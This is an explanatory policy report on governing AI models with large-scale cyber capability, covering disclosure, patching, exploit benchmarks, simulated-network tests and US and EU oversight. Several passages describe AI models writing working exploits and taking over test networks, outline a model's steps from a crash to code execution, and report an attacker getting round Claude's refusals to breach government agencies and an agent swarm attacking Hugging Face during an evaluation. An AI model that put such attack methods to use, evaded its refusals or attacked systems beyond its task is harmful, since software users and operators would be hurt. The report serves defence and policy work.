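# Governing AI systems with large-scale cyber capability: disclosure, access control and coordinated patching

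## How software flaws are found, exploited and fixed, and what AI changed

Almost all software contains vulnerabilities, or flaws, which are weaknesses in a program or its configuration that an attacker could use. Until recently, only a small number of specialists could find a serious flaw and write an exploit for it, the working code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw to do harm. Since spring 2026, some frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have done both with little human help. Claude Mythos Preview brought this to wide attention. The US company Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

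Governing AI systems with large-scale cyber capability involves deciding who learns what a model can do, who may use it, how the flaws it finds reach the people who can fix them, and how fast power companies, hospitals and banks install the fixes. These decisions all affect how software flaws are found, exploited and fixed, a process much older than AI.

### The life of one flaw

In this invented example, two volunteers maintain a small library, a package of ready-made code that other programs include, for opening picture files. A web browser, a bank's document upload page and a waterworks' control screen all include it. To work out how much memory a picture needs, the library multiplies its width by its height and by four bytes per pixel, and stores the result as a 32-bit number. That number cannot exceed 4,294,967,295, and past that point it starts again from zero. A file with a declared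 size of 65,536 pixels wide and 16,385 high takes the result just over the limit, so the library sets aside 262,144 bytes and then tries to write more than four billion into them. The surplus overwrites whatever is next in memory. An attacker who chooses that surplus carefully may get the computer to run their instructions.

The flaw is a zero-day as long as the volunteers do not know about it. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) describes a black market for zero-days and a legal market in which firms pay researchers bounties for reporting flaws.

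Suppose the finder is honest. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the manual of CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such cases, divides the handling of a flaw into six phases, starting with discovery. In the second phase, reporting, the researcher writes privately to the volunteers, or to a coordinator if nobody answers. The volunteers then validate the report by reproducing the crash and deciding how urgent it is compared with their other work. The fourth phase, remediation, removes the flaw or makes it unusable. Here, a one-line patch that rejects any picture too large for the 32-bit number is enough. A bank that cannot install the patch at once could temporarily switch off picture uploads. In the fifth phase, public awareness, the volunteers publish the patch and a short advisory.

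The last step is deployment, which means installing the patch on the machines that need it, and it can take by far the longest. The browser's maker has to build the repaired library into its browser and release a new version. The waterworks has to wait for the supplier of its control screen to do the same, and then for a day when it can stop the machine. The patch gap, the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system, might be a few days for the browser and a year for the waterworks.

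In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes the details only after an agreed time. The details are kept secret at first because a public warning can give attackers the advantage until a remedy exists. But users also deserve to know about flaws in the products they depend on, and CERT/CC concedes that there is no formula for balancing these interests.

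### Identifiers and severity scores

Before the advisory goes out, the volunteers request an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that dates from 1999. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains the list with sponsorship from the US government. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, MITRE or another authorised body, many of which are software vendors, reserves a number, vets the request and describes the type of flaw, the product and the affected code. If the vendor contests the flaw, the entry may be tagged "disputed". According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, the number is meant to let everyone be confident that they are discussing the same flaw. This matters for a picture library because the products that contain it may never mention its name.

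The flaw also receives a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In current versions, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores from 9.0 are critical. The picture flaw would probably be critical on the bank's server, since the attacker needs no account and could take over the machine. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS is not a measure of risk. The basic score does not depend on where the software runs, so it is the same for an upload page open to the internet and for a control screen that no outsider can reach. Where a maker withholds all details, NIST assumes the worst and scores the flaw at 10.

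NIST, the US standards institute, runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. It can no longer do so for all of them. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST's staff fell behind even though they processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritized flaws that attackers are known to use, flaws in software the federal government uses and flaws in especially critical software (NIST, 2026). Most of the growth in submissions came before Mythos Preview, so the model cannot have caused it.

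Most flaws are never used in a known attack. In November 2026, CNA's *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) cited a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 100,000 flaws published that year, of which 1,363, or about 1.4%, were known to have been used in real attacks. Google's threat researchers found a much lower share, 0.23% of the flaws published from January to August, according to *ИИ в помощь*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The two presumably count exploitation differently. On either figure, a defender who could predict which flaws attackers will use could put off patching the great majority.

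### Why defenders relied on delay

Attackers needed time too, and defenders came to count on it. Attackers first had to find a flaw, and a serious one could stay in code for decades because few people had the skill and patience to look. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system, that let anyone crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced the fix in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

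Anthropic's larger claim, of thousands of serious flaws, rests on its own count. But people with no stake in its sales had noticed a change before the announcement. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel, who said that worthless AI-written reports had given way to good ones within about a month. Willison also quotes Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who was spending hours a day on such reports. Public lists of flaws are weaker evidence of the same change. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about ten critical CVE entries a day over 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026, though they caution that such counts also grow with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws.

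Faster discovery also weakens the private phase of disclosure. The volunteers can keep the picture flaw secret for three months only if nobody else finds it in that time, and CERT/CC notes that other people can find the same flaw. A second discovery presumably becomes more likely if many people use similar models to search the same library.

Writing the exploit was the next delay. The oversized picture can easily crash a program, but taking control is harder because modern systems shuffle memory addresses and confine programs to sandboxes, which block access to the rest of the machine. An attacker often has to chain several flaws together. In an Anthropic test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability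 to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about this ability to build complete attack chains, rather than the ability to find flaws.

The third delay came after the patch. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed and work back to the flaw, a technique called patch diffing. This is almost trivial with the picture library, because the new line checks the size of the picture, so the old code must have failed on large ones. It used to take rare skill in a commercial product without public source code. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch, and a public exploit for the 2023 flaw Citrix Bleed took about two weeks. These delays made it tolerable to install patches monthly.

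Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much of this delay remains. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some machines have not yet been patched against. They gave Mythos Preview the changes from 18 Firefox security patches, without the accompanying explanations, and it built eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adds fixes to its public source code before it ships them to users, and the median gap for these patches was 19 days. On 21 patches for the core of Windows, where the model had to work from compiled code, it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, at about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's machines.

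These are a developer's tests of its own product, and the Firefox trials ran on the browser's JavaScript engine outside the full browser. Xiao and colleagues point out that real attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and escape detection, which still takes time. But even an approximate result matters, because if exploit writing takes a day instead of a month, a monthly patching routine leaves machines vulnerable for most of the month.

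AI has done less to speed up defenders. Models help them find flaws too, and Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. But someone must still check each report, test each patch and find a time to restart the machine. Rushing this work carries its own risks. After a run of technology outages in November 2026, security experts told CNA that emergency patches, installed within hours and often without full testing, were a likely factor, although the causes remained unclear. Aldasoro and colleagues also expect AI to worsen an older imbalance, in which a defender must protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in.

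### Who is involved, and what "disclosure" and "access control" mean

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI build the models and are the first to decide who may use them. Software makers such as Microsoft and Mozilla repair their own products. Open-source maintainers, often volunteers, look after code that anyone may use and that many commercial products contain. Cyber agencies, such as CISA in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain, issue warnings and help coordinate the response to threats. Sector regulators set and enforce the rules for one industry, as the Bank of England does in finance. Operators of power grids, waterworks and hospitals have to patch machines that they cannot easily stop. Banks face the same task, and a failure at one bank or at a shared supplier can spread to other banks.

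Disclosure can mean any of three things here. Capability reporting tells a government or the public what a model can do, ideally before its release. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure tells a software maker about a flaw. Incident reporting tells authorities or victims that harm or unauthorised access has occurred. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model, which finds the picture flaw and uses it to break into an outside company. The developer now has a capability to report to the government, a flaw to report to two volunteers and an intrusion to report to the company. The right timing also differs, because publishing the flaw early would help attackers, while an early warning about the model need not help anyone attack a particular system.

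"Access control" has two meanings. For a model, it means restricted access, where the developer offers the model, or its cyber functions, only to selected or identity-checked users. For a network, it means the passwords, permissions and internal barriers that determine who gets in and how far they can go. Restricted access is impossible to enforce for an open-weight model because anyone can download its parameters, so defenders have to rely more on network controls.

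Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI tools in cyber operations before Mythos Preview, according to the February *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) describes how a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 with the help of two commercial AI products, and took more than 150 gigabytes of data. Claude, one of the two products, refused some requests, but the attacker found ways around the refusals. Ordinary measures such as patching, changing passwords and dividing the network into sections could have closed many of the openings.

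### Main events since April 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, published the company's test results.
- 13 April: The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published its evaluation of Mythos Preview.
- 15 April: NIST stopped adding its own analysis to every CVE entry.
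- 30 April: AISI published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which, as Aldasoro and colleagues note, scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks.
- 19 May: The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors undertook to share more information and to map the cyber risks of AI models.
- 2 June: The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic would extend Mythos access to more than 15 countries; Crisanto and colleagues put the number of organisations at around 150.
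- 8 June: Xiao and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could turn published patches into exploits within hours.
- June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders; a US export-control directive then led it to cut off foreign users, until a new safeguard met the government's concerns.
- 22 June: The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) urged leaders to speed up patching.
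- 11–13 July: A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation, an incident that OpenAI described in a technical report in August.
- July: AISI estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones.
- August: The number of flaws published in the month reached 10,700, twice January's figure, according to the Google count in Kommersant.
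- October: Researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline, according to the news report *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).
- 18 November: The two senators of that headline, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, called for immediate action to protect critical infrastructure, financial institutions and widely used software.
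- November: Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in one month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, by the security firm Qualys's count in CNA.
- 21 November: Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reported new non-binding practices from the Bank of England and two other financial regulators.
- 1 December: AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network, though with their safeguards off and no human defenders present, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, points out.

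## Measuring cyber capability and reporting it before release

A model has large-scale cyber capability if it can carry out most of an attack on its own, quickly and cheaply, against many targets at once. By contrast, many AI models can help with a single cyber task, such as explaining why a program crashes or drafting a phishing email, while a person does the rest. A model that explains a software flaw to a skilled attacker might save that person an afternoon, but if it can find the flaw, write the exploit and break into a bank without help, the attacker can run a hundred copies against a hundred banks.

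Autonomy matters most here because, as long as a person has to steer each attack, the supply of skilled people limits the number of attacks. Once a model can attack without being steered, the number depends mainly on the cost of running it. The main public tests mainly measure autonomy, and some also record time and cost. They give a model one target at a time, so any figure for simultaneous targets is an inference from the cost of a single run.

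### Isolated exercises and the rate of growth

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises. Testers hide a secret string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to exploit the vulnerability to read it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos*, from gentic.news, reports that in a later AISI comparison GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and the older GPT-5.4 52.4%.

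AISI also uses such exercises to estimate how fast capability is growing. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each exercise, then calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model still succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time of the best models' horizon was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

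These estimates are rough. Only six of the exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed people on just over a third of the set. Mythos Preview solved all six long exercises every time, so AISI can no longer use them to find where it would start to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The trend before Mythos Preview still looks fairly solid, since leaving out any single model only moves the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the general software tests of METR, a research non-profit.

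### Writing exploits

A harder test gives the model a real flaw and asks for a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) contains 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It then has two hours to write an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. Only such code can read the flag, a secret string the model must retrieve to succeed. A separate AI agent checks the record of each success to see whether the model used the intended flaw or an easier one nearby.

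A run by GPT-5.4 shows how many steps it can take to turn a flaw into an exploit. The model started from five lines of JavaScript that crashed only a debugging version of V8. It found a variant that made the normal version read past the end of an object in memory, then extended this until it could read any address. With that, it located the system's own functions and redirected the program to run a command of its choice.

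Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 cases, or 17%, and GPT-5.5 solved 120, or 13%. GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. All these results are from tests with standard defences, such as the random shuffling of memory addresses, turned off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful cases with the defences on, 45 of Mythos Preview's exploits and 21 of GPT-5.5's still worked, but GPT-5.4's V8 exploit did not. The defences thus stopped about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits, so they are worth keeping on but are not enough on their own.

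The counts probably understate what an attacker could achieve. Each model had one attempt per case, and Mythos Preview was still solving new cases when Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours. The headline figures also leave out 69 runs by Mythos Preview and 90 by GPT-5.5 that reached the flag through a different flaw, which would be just as useful to an attacker. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so a perfect score may not be achievable.

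Wang and colleagues put the average cost of a GPT-5.5 attempt at $34.55, or about $31,000 for the whole set. That is roughly $260 per working exploit, counting failures. The academic authors designed the test, but employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the co-authors, and Anthropic helped run Mythos Preview. The set includes no Windows or phone vulnerabilities.

Public tests also become less informative over time, because models may learn the answers in training. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's later model, scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploit writing from known flaws. OpenAI was worried about such contamination and built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's score fell to 39% on a version without the historical flaws. That is still a high rate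 for recent browser flaws, and Astra used two zero-days in the process. But a regulator who had seen only the perfect score would have misjudged the model's reliability. Testers need a supply of new flaws, and they have some reason to keep part of a test secret.

### Simulated networks

An attack on a company takes many steps across many machines, so AISI builds practice networks, known as cyber ranges, to test models. In one range, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a fictional company's network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this attack as a chain of 32 steps in nine stages, including finding machines, stealing passwords and moving from one computer to the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower, the other early range, simulates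 an attack on an industrial control system.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger defences, and its builders planted no route for the attacker to find. The model must take over the research department's Windows systems, starting without any password for them.

| Range | Model version | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts |
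| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, early version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run |

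The early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the Cooling Tower range, so AISI learned little from that failure about the model's skill with industrial machinery. A few weeks later, a newer version with the same name solved the range. A single test before release can therefore go out of date even if no new product appears.

Time and cost also fell quickly. Zorz reports that GPT-6 Astra typically took 42.6 hours and $429 to solve Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. At the lower price, one attempt on each of a hundred similar networks would cost less than $17,000. This is only an illustration, because real networks differ and an attacker would first have to get in.

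### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A real intruder who sets off alarms may lose access within minutes. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody was watching the network during those 15 or 42 hours. Models may also be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on evasion exercises, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, the score rose from 85% to 100%.

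Both ranges are also small. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, while a large bank has many thousands. Zero Energy has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. Some of the missing features would make an attack harder, but old equipment would often make it easier. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the range may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

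Irregular partly fills this gap with a test on current, real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and found several zero-days in widely used products, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group. On this evidence, the best models can very probably take over a small, badly defended network once inside it, but their chances against an alert security team are unknown.

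Most of these tests also measure a model with its safeguards off. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's normal safety filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 under the default instructions. A capability report should therefore include results with safeguards off, which matter if someone steals the model or gets around the safeguards, and results with safeguards on, which show what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

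### The model or the system around it

A model needs a harness to carry out an attack. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory, and a good one can make a weak model look strong. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines. Their full pipeline combined several copies of the model with a search for suspicious code patterns, handcrafted test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors. It found all nine in about four minutes.

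Riegler and colleagues then removed the handcrafted parts. Without them, the model could not produce an input that triggered any of the nine flaws. It pointed to two of the faulty lines but named the correct type of flaw for only one. Almost all the capability had come from conventional tools, so a report crediting the model with all nine flaws would have been badly wrong.

The experiment provides less evidence about powerful models, because Riegler and colleagues had improved the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws and did not try larger models. ExploitGym compared different models in the same harness. With Anthropic's Claude Code, Opus 4.6 solved 15 cases and Mythos Preview solved 157, though Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. With OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.4 solved 54 and GPT-5.5 solved 120. The model made most of the difference in these comparisons, but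 harnesses matter for larger models too. Riegler and colleagues cite work on AgentFlow, a program that redesigns harnesses automatically. In that work, the same model's success rate on 89 general computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness.

Measures of safeguards can also mislead. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automated attacks on each of two older models to try to get past their refusals. An AI judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but one of the researchers read those answers and found nothing that would help anyone do harm. For GPT-4o, the share fell only from 60.9% to 45.8% after the researcher's review. A rule that banned any model above 30% on the AI judge's count would have banned both. One person's reading is weak evidence for exact figures, but three automatic graders using a published scoring guide also found GPT-4o far worse.

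A law could regulate AI models, the harnesses built around them, or the companies that develop them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act treats a model as a component and a system as a setup ready for use, with very different duties for each. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever builds a harness should have to assess what it can do, and that the Act does not clearly cover this person. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only after using about a third of the original training computation, and building a harness uses none. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large AI developers as companies, whatever models they make.

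The duty to report before release should fall on the developer, because nobody else has the model yet. The developer cannot foresee every harness that others will build, so its result is a lower bound on the model's capability. Riegler and colleagues want developers to describe the result that way and to disclose the test conditions. A figure such as "157 of 898" means little unless readers know the harness, the time limit and which defences were switched off. Criminals will not report on the harnesses they build, but commercial testers and security companies could report on theirs.

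### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Test results have consequences only if someone has decided in advance what should follow from them. OpenAI did this in its Preparedness Framework, which defines two levels of dangerous cyber capability. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity level in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

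OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September. Besides the benchmark results, it cited tests by experts in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took over the computer when the browser opened a single file. Astra also combined several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

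The designation led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development, tighten the isolation of its training systems and train the model to refuse more. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden cyber help in OpenAI's test, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also held back the most advanced cyber functions from most users. It then released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

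A threshold like this is valuable because the company commits itself before it knows the result. But OpenAI writes the definition, judges the evidence and decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. The definition also leaves room for judgement. Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", while OpenAI concluded that Astra could exploit many hardened systems. Both can be true if the companies define "hardened" differently, but an outsider cannot easily check whether they do.

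### The voluntary review in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agency CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber capability and a voluntary review for developers. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

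Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners". The government can help choose those partners. The access period may come well before the public gets the model, although press reports often describe it as 30 days before release. This section of the order cannot be used as authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models, and the order has no penalty for developers that don't take part.

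The administration finished the framework by early August and arranged a meeting with companies (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It did not publish the framework. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither side has to publish the results or say who took part. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

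So the public record shows that a review exists and that at least one important model went through it, but not whether the review found anything, changed a release or led to a patch. Other government work has been more open. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices for accidents during training and testing (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*).

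### Powers under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, to evaluate their models and reduce the dangers. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, as Riegler and colleagues summarise them, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, including by requesting access, and restrict the model's availability if necessary. Article 101 also allows it to impose fines.

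Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's public criteria. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. Any company can check whether it has passed that figure, but the size of a training run is a weak indicator of hacking skill. The American threshold rightly measures that skill, but outsiders cannot see what the threshold is. The EU's powers also differ from a routine review, because the AI Office must decide to use them and know what to ask for.

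### Should reporting be compulsory?

The first argument for mandatory testing is that developers who would prefer not to take part can decline voluntary testing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and that private testers lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations.

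Defenders of the voluntary approach worry about delay and bureaucracy, and the order rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Two months is a long time if hospitals and banks are waiting to use the same model to find flaws in their systems. The bill partly addresses this by allowing release if the government misses its deadline. Defenders can also point out that the leading companies already cooperate. In early December, the signatories of a separate White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

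But companies may be cooperating under pressure. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (hightechir) notes that the government helps choose who gets early access, and that a developer must join to learn whether its model is covered. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". If so, developers bear much of the burden of a licence without the published rules and rights of appeal that a licensing law could provide. Smaller developers may suffer most. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

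Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the review mainly gives the government early knowledge of what is coming, some of it useful for its own cyber operations. Those operations are a reason to keep some details secret, but they also give the NSA mixed motives, since it may want to use a flaw that a bank would want fixed. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a compromise borrowed from export controls. For decades, governments have published the thresholds at which encryption products need review while keeping their assessment methods classified. They could likewise publish the criteria for which AI models need review, and test those models with new, secret questions.

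The case for requiring developers to report cyber test results before release is stronger than the case for requiring them to get permission. Frontier developers already run these tests, so sending the results to a government takes little extra work and need not delay a release. A permission requirement would make officials judge whether a model is safe enough, which current tests cannot establish. Reporting would still give cyber agencies time to warn operators. It would do little about foreign open-weight models, because their developers may ignore the requirement and governments may be unable to test the models until after their public release.

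The timing of a report matters as much as whether it is mandatory. AISI published the Zero Energy result for GPT-6 Astra on 1 December, almost three months after the model's release. The two versions of Mythos Preview also show that one report per model name is not enough. The American AI Security Act would require a new review after any substantial modification, but regulators would still have to decide what counts as substantial, given that a few more weeks of training can double a model's success rate.

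## How long defenders keep a head start

An early warning about a model is useful only if defenders have time to act on it. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview to give them a head start, a period in which vetted defenders have a capability that attackers in general do not. The argument for doing this has four premises: a few developers reach the capability first, others follow only after a delay, defenders can find and repair the important flaws during that delay, and operators install the repairs before attackers catch up.

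Each premise can be true for some defenders but not others. Four months might be plenty of time to patch a browser that updates itself, but far too little for a waterworks that stops its machines only once a year.

### Whether only a few developers have the capability

Anthropic's lead over other closed developers was short. AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 23 days after the Mythos announcement, and Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that the capability was not unique to Mythos. A second developer does not end defenders' head start if it also controls who can use its model, but each new developer has to make that choice for itself.

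Some people doubted that attackers needed such a model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without it. The security company Aisle claimed that its AI agents were outperforming Mythos in several tests. Aisle has a commercial interest in that claim, and the claim is about a whole system, not just a model.

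Claims that weaker models can reproduce Mythos's findings depend heavily on how much help those models get. Once Anthropic had announced a flaw in OpenBSD, anyone repeating the search knew it existed and roughly where to look. Someone who shows a model only the faulty function has already done most of the searching. Handcrafted inputs and conventional tools can do much of the remaining work, as they did for the small model Riegler and colleagues tested. A fair reproduction would give the model the whole program without hints, count its false alarms and require a working exploit.

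### How far behind the open models are

The best public estimate of the delay is in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber exercises. It then matched each open-weight model with a closed model that had a similar success rate and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind. Another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched a closed model that was five months older.

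The gap was wider on long attacks. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier of cyber capability. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits the best open model better than open models in general. It is the right figure for defenders to plan with, because attackers can choose to download the best open model.

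AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months, so the gap seems to be shrinking. In July, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rated GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6.

AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. It also treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had few such networks. A model that gets stuck in one may lack hacking skill or just be bad at following a long plan. Most importantly, AISI compared open models with closed ones from before the jump in capability in April, and it said the result could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

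The estimate of four to seven months also measures the time between two releases. Defenders get all of that time as a head start only if the developer keeps the closed model, or at least its cyber functions, away from attackers. Opus 4.6 was generally available from February, so attackers could try to misuse it long before GLM-5.2 came out.

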